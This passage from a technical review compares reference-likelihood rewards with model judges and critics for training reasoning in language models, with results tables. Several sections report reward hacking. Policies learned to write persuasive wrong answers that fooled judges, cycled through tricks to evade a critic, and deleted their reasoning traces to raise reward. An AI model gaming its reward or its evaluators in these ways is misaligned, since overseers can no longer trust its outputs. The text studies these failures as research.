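The rewards differ more in how the models spread their probability. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds almost nothing to the probability reward but adds 4.6 to the log-probability reward. A policy trained on the log-probability reward therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which gives it the lowest perplexity in the table. This also makes it more likely to sample a wrong answer, and its accuracy falls to 34.7%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this is why earlier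 work found log-probability rewards disappointing on MATH.

### The traces disappear

No rule can mark answers when the references are long, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well each model predicted references that it hadn't trained on. The table gives the perplexity, with the average trace length in brackets. A length of five tokens means the trace is empty, because the count includes formatting. JEPO, explained later in this section, is a refinement of the log-probability reward.

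| Training | Proofs, Llama | Proofs, Qwen | Instructions, Llama | Instructions, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| SFT | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Log-probability reward | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| Average token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
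| Probability reward | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |

The probability reward taught the models nothing about proofs, as expected given that the probability of a long text is close to zero. It did change them on Alpaca, for better or worse, perhaps because some Alpaca responses are short enough to have a non-negligible probability.

The log-probability reward matched SFT in all four columns, but the models almost stopped writing traces. Llama's traces on proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 are formatting. In effect, the trace term of the update removed the trace, while the imitation term kept training the models as SFT would.

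Kwiatkowski and colleagues call log-probability rewards a universal method because no other reward they tested works on both kinds of reference. This is true of the training signal, but the long-reference results give no reason to prefer the reward to SFT, which reaches the same perplexity without generating several traces for every prompt.

The perplexities are also weak evidence of quality, because a model can predict a mathematician's next word quite well without being able to find a proof. Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't grade any proofs or responses that the models wrote, so the experiment can't show whether any model became better at proving theorems.

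### Why the traces shrink, and attempts to keep them

Even before training, the Llama model's own traces seem to make it worse at predicting a reference proof. It predicts the proof better when the proof directly follows the question than when a trace comes between them.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and measured how trace length correlates with the log-probability of the reference. The correlation was slightly positive when they pooled all the proof problems, but clearly negative on average within a single problem. The two can differ because some problems lead to both longer traces and more predictable proofs. Training favours shorter traces because it compares traces for the same prompt, where the correlation is negative.

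The correlation within problems is also negative on MATH, where the traces shrink at first and then recover. With the plain probability of the answer as the reward, the correlation is slightly positive and the traces don't shrink. So the correlation explains why the decline begins, but not why the traces recover on short answers and not on proofs.

One remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, and another is to subtract reward for every token by which a trace falls short of a minimum length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried minimums between 100 and 500 tokens and set the length penalty to roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its traces. Both remedies kept the traces long, but the models then predicted the references less well.

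They also tried to remove the initial handicap. They had the original Llama model write a fixed set of traces, then trained it to predict each reference proof after one of these traces, without training it to produce the traces. When reinforcement learning started from this prepared model, the traces settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of SFT. This is the most informative of the failed remedies, because the traces no longer did much harm but still gave no measurable benefit.

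Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that long traces may take longer to train, because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens deserve credit. This would fit the dip and recovery on mathematics, but it doesn't explain why the dip occurs only with log-probability rewards. If it were right, a length penalty should also help, by giving the traces time to improve.

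They also suggest that a long reference may let the model reason internally. A model does some computation for every token it reads or predicts, so it can work things out while predicting a 500-token proof. A three-token answer allows too little computation for that, so the model needs a written trace. They propose testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long, to see whether traces stop helping at some length.

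The earlier lemma example suggests a simpler possibility, which is that the reference itself may reveal so much that a trace adds little. If so, a trace could earn almost no reward even when it would be very useful to a model that has to write its own proof, because during training the model always sees the correct beginning of a proof.

### JEPO and longer training

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, report a better result on proofs. Their method, JEPO, starts from the overall chance that the policy would write the reference, averaged over all the traces it might produce. The aim is to raise the logarithm of that average. The log-probability reward instead raises the average of the logarithms, which can never be higher:

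average of log π(a*|x,z) ≤ log of the average of π(a*|x,z).

This is Jensen's inequality, from which the method takes its name. The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose the policy writes two traces equally often, and the reference has a probability of 0.5 after the first and 0.0001 after the second. The logarithm of the average probability is about −1.4, while the average of the logarithms is about −5.0. The policy would write the reference about a quarter of the time, but the log-probability reward penalises it heavily for the second trace.

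The gap has an exact interpretation. It equals a standard measure of distance, the KL divergence, between the traces the policy writes now and the traces one would infer after seeing the reference. Other researchers have proposed training a separate model to write traces with the reference in view, which could close the gap. Tang and colleagues avoid the cost of a second model by averaging over several traces before taking the logarithm. With n traces, the objective is

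log [ (1/n) · Σᵢ π(a*|x,zᵢ) ].

With one trace, this is the ordinary log-probability reward. As n grows, it approaches the true value. Tang and colleagues mostly use four.

When the reference is long, the change strongly affects which traces get credit. The table shows four invented traces for a proof. Both methods credit each trace by comparing it with the other three. The figures are from before any rescaling.

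| Log-probability of the reference | Credit under the log-probability reward | Credit under JEPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −545 | +10.0 | +4.7 |
| −550 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| −555 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| −560 | −10.0 | −0.3 |

JEPO reinforces the best trace and hardly distinguishes among the others. This may suit problems where one good idea is enough, but it discards much of the information in the group.

It also explains an apparent conflict over dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. Tang and colleagues warn that JEPO doesn't work well on proofs with this division, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it made little difference to the plain log-probability reward. In the plain reward, the division only changes how much weight each prompt gets. In JEPO, it happens before the averaging, so the four traces above would look almost equally good.

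Tang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH, JEPO reached about the same test accuracy as training with a verifier that recognises equivalent expressions. On a broader set of mathematics problems, only some of which have checkable answers, JEPO did better than training with the verifier, partly because it can use the problems that verifier-based training has to leave out. Being able to train on such problems is the practical argument for reference-likelihood rewards.

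Tang and colleagues report that models trained with JEPO predict reference proofs better than models trained with SFT. They take this as evidence that reasoning traces are useful for long proofs. This comparison again measures likelihood, not whether the model can write a correct proof.

When Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO, it only matched SFT on proofs, and Llama's reasoning traces shrank to 34 tokens. They point out that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and suggest that long references may need far more computation than short ones. Tang and colleagues also used larger models. They found that the imitation term needs a weight of about 1 on proofs, compared with 0.01 or less on MATH, so even their more successful runs rely heavily on imitation.

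### Planning the next chapter of a novel

The best evidence that a long reference can teach something other than imitation comes from fiction. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters to plan the next chapter of a book. They used 30 novels from 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and kept four for testing. The training set had 1,004 chapters.

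The policy reads about 6,400 tokens of background, including a sketch of the whole story, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model reads the background and the plan, and the training program computes that model's perplexity on the chapter the novelist wrote. After training, the same frozen model writes a new chapter from the plan.

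The reward, VR-CLI, depends on how much the plan lowers the perplexity:

| Fall in perplexity | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These small percentages apply to every token, so a 1% fall in perplexity adds about 25 to the log-probability of a 2,500-token chapter.

VR-CLI has no imitation term because its scoring model is frozen. This helps show whether the reward teaches reasoning, since the frozen model can't learn the novelists' style and any improvement has to come from the plan. Tang and colleagues see the missing term as a limitation, because the method then optimises only part of the likelihood.

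The seven-billion-parameter model's traces didn't collapse, averaging 777 words before training and 796 after. Its plans for the test books also became more useful to the scoring model. In science fiction, they lowered perplexity by an average of 0.68% before training and 1.68% after. In historical fiction, they raised it by an average of 0.33% before training but lowered it by 0.60% after.

Gurung and Lapata then asked people who work in creative writing to compare chapters from the trained planner with chapters from each alternative. Each comparison had 20 pairs, with one judgement per pair. The table shows how often the judges preferred the trained planner's chapters.

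| Quality | Over the original model without a plan (%) | Over the original model with its own plan (%) | Over SFT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 | 89.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 | 89.5 |
| Development | 52.9 | 66.7 | 89.5 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 | 88.9 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 | 90.0 |

The middle column matters most because it separates the effect of training from the effect of having a plan. Its overall figure of 64.7% equals 11 wins out of 17, which would fit 20 judgements with three ties left out. A fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 17 tosses about 17% of the time. The 76.5% in the first column equals 13 out of 17, and a fair coin gives at least that many heads about 2.5% of the time. So the results give decent evidence that readers prefer chapters with a trained plan to chapters without one, but only weak evidence that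 they prefer trained plans to untrained ones.

The gains over the original model are in creativity and language, with almost no difference in plot and characters. This is also odd, because a better plan should help most with plot. With so few judgements, the pattern may be chance.

The reward tracks human preference loosely. Across 60 comparisons, Gurung and Lapata found a rank correlation of 0.33 between the fall in perplexity and the readers' choices. This supports their assumption that a plan which makes the real chapter more predictable also tends to produce a better new chapter, but the correlation is weak enough that a plan could often do one without the other. The new chapters were also much worse than the real ones. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the novelist's chapter, so Gurung and Lapata left it out of the main comparisons.

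After training, the larger model quoted much more of the background material in its traces. The share of three-word sequences in the traces that didn't appear in that material fell from 61% to 30%. Picking out the relevant facts is part of planning a chapter, but it is a different skill from finding the idea behind a proof.

### Why the results differ

The choice of metric can't fully explain the split. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured likelihood and Gurung and Lapata relied mainly on human readers, but Gurung and Lapata's trained plans also improved the likelihood of the novels. Model size can't fully explain it either. Even the three-billion-parameter planner wrote traces averaging 722 words, down from 846, although readers saw less benefit from its training.

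The frozen scoring model is a more promising explanation. When the policy scores its own traces, the imitation term steadily makes it better at predicting the reference without reasoning, so a trace has less to add. A frozen scoring model doesn't improve in this way, so a good plan stays useful throughout training. But the traces in the proof experiment began to shrink almost immediately, and the negative correlation with length was there before training started, so the policy's learning can't have started the decline. It may still have prevented a recovery.

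The thresholds in VR-CLI may matter just as much. Early plans raised the perplexity by 0.06% on average for the seven-billion-parameter model, so they were slightly harmful, like the early traces on proofs. A policy trained on the log-probability reward gains by deleting a harmful trace, but VR-CLI gives 0 to both a harmful plan and an empty one, so the policy can earn reward only by finding a useful plan. Gurung and Lapata also sampled 16 plans per prompt, compared with 4 traces in the proof experiment, which made it more likely that at least one would help.

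The scoring model's input also differs. In the story experiment, the model receives a finished plan without the reasoning behind it, so false starts can't disturb its predictions. The plan also draws on a synopsis of the chapter the model has to predict, whereas a theorem comes with no summary of its proof.

The planner beat SFT so easily because the SFT baseline was weak. Gurung and Lapata fine-tuned that baseline on about 1,000 chapters, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 50,000 proofs. The fine-tuned model became so repetitive that readers preferred the original model in 85% of comparisons. Gurung and Lapata had selected its best checkpoint by how well it predicted unseen chapters, so its failure also shows that likelihood can be a misleading measure of quality for long texts.

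An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations by training on NuminaProof with a frozen scoring model, both with and without thresholds, and having mathematicians grade the proofs. If the model still wrote reasoning traces but its proofs got no better, the reward would have preserved only the appearance of reasoning.

### Log-probability rewards as a baseline elsewhere

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) tested log-probability rewards on shorter tasks in *SoftmaxGRPO*, a study of how to turn a group's rewards into updates. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with either the log-probability of the reference or its negative perplexity as the reward, and reported whichever did better on each task. The tasks were GSM8K, which consists of school word problems; Countdown, which asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24; and DeepMath, which covers more general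 mathematics.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | Countdown (%) | DeepMath (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| SFT | 68.3 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
| Log-probability or perplexity reward | 71.2 | 2.2 | 37.7 |
| Verifier, standard group comparison | 73.5 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

The reward slightly beats SFT on two tasks and fails completely on Countdown. Many expressions can reach 24, but the reward favours only the one in the reference. That can't be the whole reason, since SFT also learns from single examples and reaches 40.7%. A small model that can't yet solve these puzzles may rarely write a trace that makes the reference expression more likely, leaving little good reasoning to reinforce.

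SFT scores much higher here than in the MATH experiment above because the training examples include worked solutions written by stronger models, so SFT can imitate the working as well as the answer. Where such solutions exist, the reward has a much harder baseline to beat. The gap to the verifier on DeepMath is still 13 points.

Hernandez and colleagues also trained on poems and on summaries of council meetings, but there they rewarded the policy for sharing words with the reference and didn't test log-probability rewards. This reward scores the policy's own text, so the policy has to write the whole answer without seeing the correct beginning of the reference. With the standard group comparison, the policy scored 54.6 on poems and 62 on summaries, compared with 53.7 and 55 for SFT. With the new comparison the paper is named after, it scored 68.0 and 70.

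Long references can therefore serve as more than texts to imitate, even when the reward is as crude as word overlap, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. The scores come from a model judge, whose ratings correlated with a single human rater's at 0.74 on 30 poems and 0.89 on 30 summaries.

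## Does it make training less dependent on judges?

With a reference-likelihood reward, no judge has to grade the policy's answers during training, which is a real advantage because policies learn to exploit judges. But people still choose the references before training, and people or models still decide afterwards whether the policy has improved. Training a judge on the references may also work better than scoring their likelihood. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compared the two, and the policy trained with a judge wrote poems that got much higher ratings, although the likelihood reward in the comparison was weak.

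### How judges fail

Judges add computation to training because a model judge has to read every attempt and often reasons at length before giving a verdict. When Cai and colleagues used the policy itself as the judge, each training step took 15% longer than with a rule-based verifier on one task and 32% longer on another. Likelihood rewards avoid this extra computation, but in practice they can save little or nothing, as Xiao and colleagues' timings showed.

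Judges are also biased in ways that have little to do with quality. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point to self-preference bias, where a model favours its own outputs, and position bias, where the verdict depends on the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues also mention a bias towards longer answers. They note that a panel of different judges can reduce some of these effects.

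Reinforcement learning makes such flaws worse. Suppose a judge gives high marks to a few bad answers because they open with a confident phrase. Training reinforces whatever scores above average, so the phrase becomes more common, and an error that was rare at first can come to account for much of the reward. Pan and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. Developers train a reward model on a finite set of texts, but as the policy changes, it writes texts that look less like them, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

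Yang and colleagues collect several examples. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges could reward answers containing only punctuation or a generic opening to a line of reasoning. In a 2026 paper by Zhou (separate from the VeriFree paper), a policy trained against a judge that had no reference learned to make wrong answers more convincing without getting more answers right. Those wrong answers could also mislead judges from other model families. This weakens the case for panels of judges, which only help if their members make different mistakes.

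A judge that keeps learning can also reinforce its own errors. In a system called SPELL, a model graded answers and then trained on the majority vote of its own verdicts. With no other evidence, it could drift toward marking every answer correct. SPELL limits this drift by checking the judge on questions that a rule can settle.

Rubrics split a judgement into explicit criteria, which makes the standard easier to inspect. But a rubric can omit something important, and Yang and colleagues report that policies can learn to exploit a rubric's biases during training.

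### Why a likelihood reward is harder to exploit

A judge scores the policy's answer, so the policy can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. A likelihood reward measures how probable the reference is given the policy's trace, and the policy doesn't have access to the reference when it writes that trace. Flattery or a confident tone won't make a reference such as "6" more probable. The reward increases much only if the trace helps predict a text that someone else wrote.

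A likelihood reward's errors also tend to be less harmful than a judge's. It often under-rewards good reasoning that leads to a different wording, as in the example of 8/5 and 1.6, whereas judges sometimes reward bad answers. Yang and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately noisy verifiers, in which accepting wrong answers generally did more damage than rejecting right ones. Systematically rejecting right answers tended to delay learning, while accepting wrong answers in ways the policy could exploit led to plateaus or collapse.

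The policy can still find shortcuts. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with long references, it raised its reward by deleting its reasoning. It could also make a reference more likely by writing a trace that predicts the reference's format or style without getting closer to its content. These shortcuts seem less dangerous than persuasive wrong answers, but the reward can fail to track good reasoning even without a judge.

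### Where people and models still judge

Someone has to decide which texts are good enough to serve as references. Cai and colleagues argue that expert demonstrations are abundant, citing highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers as an example. Each upvote is a reader's judgement, so a reward built on these answers uses thousands of judgements people have already made. The poems they use come from the Poetry Foundation, whose editors chose what to publish.

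This stage also involves model judgements. For the novel-planning experiment, Gurung and Lapata used Llama 3.3 70B to write the story sketches and character sheets that the planner reads, then used a model to check the character sheets against the story and remove inaccurate material.

Moving judgement to before training is still useful because people can check a fixed set of references once, at their own pace, without the policy influencing the result. A judge used during training has to stay reliable while the policy adapts to it over thousands of updates.

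A model also has to supply the probabilities, and in most of these methods that model is the policy itself. The reference provides some independence because the policy can't choose it, but it only specifies the answer the reasoning should reach. The policy still determines how much a trace raises the probability of that answer, so it can reward its own mistakes. Suppose the reference for a patient is "prescribe antibiotics", and the policy has wrongly learned that antibiotics cure viral infections. A trace that diagnoses a virus may make the reference more probable and earn a reward, although a doctor reading it would object. The policy's scoring also changes during training, so rewards may rise because the traces improve or just because the policy has learned to give such references a higher probability. Gurung and Lapata avoid this second problem by scoring with a frozen copy of the original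 model, but the copy has the same mistaken associations that the policy started with.

Researchers still use judges to evaluate the trained models. Gurung and Lapata relied on human readers because a story has no correct continuation, and Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 score their model's poems. A flawed judge does less damage in evaluation than in training because the model doesn't learn from its scores. But it can affect the result if researchers use it to choose which version of the model to keep. Cai and colleagues kept the version with the best validation performance, which for poems presumably means the one GPT-5 rated highest.

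### Is this reward "beyond human evaluation"?

Yang and colleagues place reference-based scoring under the heading "reward beyond human evaluation". Their survey sorts training methods into five levels by what people must keep supplying as training goes on:

| Level | What the survey places there |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | People supply an answer, preference or judgement for each task |
| 1 | A reusable judge, reward model or rubric applies human criteria to many answers |
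| 2 | The reward comes from references, the model's own confidence or agreement, or events in an environment |
| 3 | The model's tasks and environments also change or grow during training |
| 4 | Rewards, tasks and the policy develop together, while people set goals and safety limits |

The level-2 label describes the scoring step well but is a poor guide to how much human work remains. The survey puts exact matching against a human-written answer key at level 0 and VeriFree at level 2. But when only one string counts as correct, the two rewards are equal on average, and both need the same answer key.

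Yang and colleagues largely concede this. They say the levels concern the evidence used to score an attempt, and that people may have written the references. They also recommend evaluating a reward's cost, independence and validity separately, which is more informative than a single level. A reference-likelihood reward can take little compute once references exist. It is partly independent of the policy, and its validity depends on how well one text represents all the good answers.

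### A judge that learns from the references

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses questions paired with expert answers, as a reference-likelihood reward does, but it trains a judge on them. This judge, which they call a critic, learns to tell the expert's answer from the policy's, while the policy learns to write answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's.

In theory, this has the same aim as JEPO. Instead of estimating the reference's average probability from a few traces, however, Cai and colleagues look for a reward r(a,x) that would lead a policy to give the references a high probability. If training maximises r but also penalises distance from the original model π₀ with strength β, the best policy satisfies

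π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(r(a,x)/β).

Substituting this into the likelihood of the references gives a rule for improving r by raising it on the experts' answers and lowering it on the policy's. A critic trained to tell the two apart does roughly the same thing.

The version they use in practice departs from the derivation to make training more stable. One language model plays both roles. As the critic, it reads the question and both answers without labels, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. On the two mathematical tasks, the rewards were as follows:

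| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that guesses between the two answers averages 0.5, so it does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure of its choice. When the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic does best to declare a tie, and the policy gets 0.6. The critic can thus learn to check whether answers are equivalent without anyone writing rules for it.

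Unlike a likelihood reward, a critic can give credit to a good answer that differs from the reference. On Countdown, a critic that checks the arithmetic should score another expression that reaches 24 about as highly as the expert's.

### What the comparison found

Cai and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions for Countdown. It also wrote a short prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, so the original poem could serve as the reference. The poem score below is GPT-5's rating from 0 to 100. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the human one, over 256 test poems.

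| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion (%) | DeepMath, 1.5 billion (%) | DeepMath, 7 billion (%) | Poem score, 1.5 billion | Poem score, 7 billion | Wins over human poem, 7 billion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 36.4 | 55.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 67.8 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
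| Verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

RARO beats the likelihood reward in every column. On DeepMath, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so RARO's 3.6-point lead with the smaller model could be chance, but its 8.2-point lead with the larger one probably isn't. The 8.2-point lead is about half the gap between the likelihood reward and the verifier.

The Countdown result also suggests that the policy learned to reason. SFT scored 40.7% regardless of the token budget. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens and 54.4% with 2,048, and the same model reached 61.3% with 4,096. In its traces, the model tries one combination after another and rejects those that miss 24.

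The table's figures for SFT, the likelihood reward and the verifier on the smaller model match those in Hernandez and colleagues' later paper to the decimal, on both Countdown and DeepMath. The two papers almost certainly share one set of baseline runs, so the table doesn't add a second piece of evidence against likelihood rewards on Countdown.

### How strong was the likelihood reward?

Cai and colleagues tried two likelihood rewards and reported whichever did better on each task. The first was 0.1 times the log-probability of the reference, with a floor of −1, so it stops varying once the log-probability falls below −10. A 100-token poem stays above that limit only if the model gives its tokens a probability of about 90% on average. For practically every poem, all traces would get −1 and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

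The floor may have caused problems on Countdown too. A 15-token expression reaches the floor when its average token probability is below about 51%, and an untrained model that solves 2% of the puzzles will often assign lower probabilities than that.

The other variant was ten divided by the perplexity of the reference, which still works for long texts. But if a poem's perplexity is 20, a trace that lowers it by 1% raises the reward by only about 0.005. This signal might be too weak unless training magnifies differences within the group. Cai and colleagues also describe using the likelihood reward only for reinforcement learning, with no imitation term. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability reward had such a term and matched SFT on long references, whereas Cai and colleagues' likelihood reward fell 10 points short of SFT on the larger model's poems.

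The experiment shows that a trained critic can beat two simple likelihood rewards, but not that it would beat a well-tuned one, such as VR-CLI's, which uses a frozen scoring model and graded thresholds. On short answers, the comparisons with VeriFree and RLPR showed only small differences between likelihood rewards and model-based verifiers.

Other results suggest the gain on poems may come from scoring the policy's own writing, which doesn't always require a judge. At its best, Hernandez and colleagues' word-overlap reward did as well on poems as RARO did with a policy of the same size (68.0 against 67.8). Both papers report the same SFT score, so they probably used the same tests. But the word-overlap reward did this well only with their new way of comparing attempts, so the training method mattered a lot.

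Cai and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, which assumes, without a judge, that the expert's answer is better than one the policy wrote and trains the policy to make it relatively more probable. On the three-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO scored 69.8 on poems, close to RARO's 71.9, but GPT-5 rated its poems above the human ones in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 17.2% for RARO. Iterative DPO's results also varied widely between training rounds.

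The poetry figures are harder to interpret because GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and graded how well the poems met them. A policy could score well by following prompts closely in a style that language models rate highly, and human readers of poetry might not agree.

### What it takes to keep a critic honest

RARO's critic has the same weaknesses as other judges, even though it can see a reference. Cai and colleagues found that the policy cycled through tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. To counter this, they drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, the critic's rewards swung wildly after about 300 training steps, and it eventually declared ties by default.

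They repeated the DeepMath experiment on the smaller model with one component removed at a time:

| Version of RARO | DeepMath accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No store of past answers | 35.4 |

The likelihood reward scored 37.7 on the same test, so a critic without the right safeguards did no better and possibly worse. This is a good practical argument for likelihood rewards, which have no critic to stabilise. Even with the full method, the rewards of both policy and critic oscillated during training on poems.

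Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a critic to treat all expert texts as good and all policy texts as bad encourages it to recognise style rather than quality. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from experts' full reasoning traces. It counts a policy's trace as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it doesn't. It also uses expert traces with inserted errors as bad examples.

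Comparing the final answer with a stored one makes style a less useful clue, but it is also the ordinary way to check mathematics. The method therefore effectively uses a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues call it verifier-free because it uses only the demonstrations. This check would be hard to apply to a poem or a legal memo.

Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with SFT on nine combinations of model and dataset. When they chose the best of three R-AIRL versions for each combination, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with the best version and 70.1% with SFT, but only 38.4% with the version that scores every token. The main comparison doesn't include a likelihood reward, so it can't show whether the critic was worth the extra difficulty.

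### Rubrics and other judges that read references

A less adversarial option is to have a judge grade the policy's answer against the reference. Learned policies could persuade the judge in Zhou's experiment, which had no reference to check against. *Seed1.5 Thinking*, one of the systems Yang and colleagues review, uses a model to assess whether a response agrees with the reference, and gives graded credit where exact matching is too strict.

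Another method in the survey, Rubrics as Rewards, turns expert answers into a rubric for each prompt. Suppose a reference says to give a certain drug at 5 mg after checking kidney function. The rubric might require an answer to name the drug, give the dose and mention the kidney check. A paraphrase of the reference would meet all three requirements, although its wording would affect a likelihood reward. But an answer that met them and added a dangerous second drug could also get full marks. The rubric narrows the judge's task, but its writer has to anticipate what could go wrong in an answer.

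Training can also combine likelihood rewards with rubrics. *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, as described in Yang and colleagues' survey, gives more weight to reference tokens whose probability varies between traces. This could help with long references, where many tokens are easy to predict whatever the trace contains. The method also uses rubrics as filters, to reject traces that a likelihood score alone would accept.

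Developers of large models also continue to use preferences. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 196 billion parameters, describes reinforcement learning that combines verifiable signals with preference feedback, so the training still depends partly on human or model preferences.

### No score without a reference

Once a model is in use, there is usually no reference to score, so the reward can't replace the radiologist. The same limit applies when a novelist asks VR-CLI's planner for help with an unfinished book. Training may have made the planner's plans better, but the reward can't score this particular plan without the next chapter.

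Sometimes a reference arrives later, such as the radiologist's final report. A hospital could use such reports for systemic oversight, but a score based on them couldn't catch an error until the radiologist had done the work.

A learned critic can score answers without a reference. Cai and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each question and ran a knockout tournament in which the critic voted four times on each pair. For the seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure improved the model trained on the likelihood reward only from 49.3% to 51.0%. On poems, the tournament left RARO's win rate over the human originals at 25.0%, so how well the critic chooses seems to depend on the task.

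Fanconi and colleagues also used their critic to choose among 16 answers, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The critic can score individual steps too, and it located reasoning errors with up to 86.1% accuracy. Scoring steps is closer to monitoring than running a tournament, which produces a winner even when every answer is wrong. In the DeepMath test above, nearly a third of the winners were wrong.

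Anyone relying on such a critic would also need to know what it rewards. Cai and colleagues say that its written explanations don't yield a compact, stable set of criteria, and that it may reward very different answers at different points in training.

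## For how many tasks do usable references exist?

People have already written answers to a vast number of questions, almost always without model training in mind. Libraries hold novels and proofs, and forums hold worked solutions. If a reference-likelihood reward could use this text as it stands, it would need no new labelling. Cai and colleagues consider expert demonstrations abundant for many tasks without verifiers. They want to try front-end software and long scientific articles next, because good examples of both are plentiful online.

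The argument works well for published writing and much less well for most other work. To be usable, a reference has to come with the task it answers and the information its author had. It also can't be so far above the policy's ability that none of the policy's reasoning makes it more probable.

### What the datasets contain

The table shows some of the datasets that researchers have used to train models on references.

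| Task | Examples | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | About 40,000 | A published poem |
| Countdown puzzles | 131,000 | An expression found by GPT-5 |
| Mathematics problems (DeepMath) | About 103,000 | A short final answer |
| Medical exam questions (MedicalQA) | 12,000 | An answer of at most 50 characters |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages (DROP) | 12,000 | An answer of at most 50 characters |
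| Olympiad problems (OmniMath) | 4,428 | A worked solution |

The two largest sets have short answers that a program can check. The sets with long human-written references are smaller, as are the sets of roughly 50,000 proofs and 1,004 novel chapters in the experiments on long texts. These sets are large enough to train small models, so the number of texts may matter less than which tasks they cover.

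Cai and colleagues note that the existing benchmarks for unverifiable tasks have no official training data, so they built their own set. Even the poems needed extra work, because a poem on a website doesn't answer any particular request. GPT-5 had to invent a request for each one. The policy therefore learns to meet requests that a model guessed from the answer, and these may differ from what people ask for.

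The Countdown solutions are pseudo-references, targets that a model wrote in place of a human reference. Cai and colleagues discarded every puzzle that GPT-5 couldn't solve. This does little harm in a test of training methods, but a set built this way can't supply references for problems that current models can't solve.

### Private work, new questions and long tasks

Cai and colleagues give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples of important work without verifiers. Public references for much of this work are hard to find. Banks and law firms keep most of their analyses and memos confidential, along with the client documents needed to understand them. A firm could train a model on its own files, but nobody has upvoted those files, so someone would have to decide which ones are good enough. Public substitutes can differ a lot from the real work. For example,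 the medical questions in the table come from exams, and a 50-character answer is much simpler than a patient's treatment plan.

Experts could write new references, but this is likely to be expensive. If a specialist took half an hour per answer, 10,000 references would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full-time for a year. Cai and colleagues describe even collecting preferences between answers as expensive, though choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker than writing one.

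A new research question has no reference until someone answers it. Researchers could train a model on questions that people have since answered, as the novel-planning experiment did with chapters that already existed. But the model may have seen well-known answers in earlier training, and recent results that it can't have seen are much rarer. Journals also publish more successes than failures, so there would be few references for ideas that don't work.

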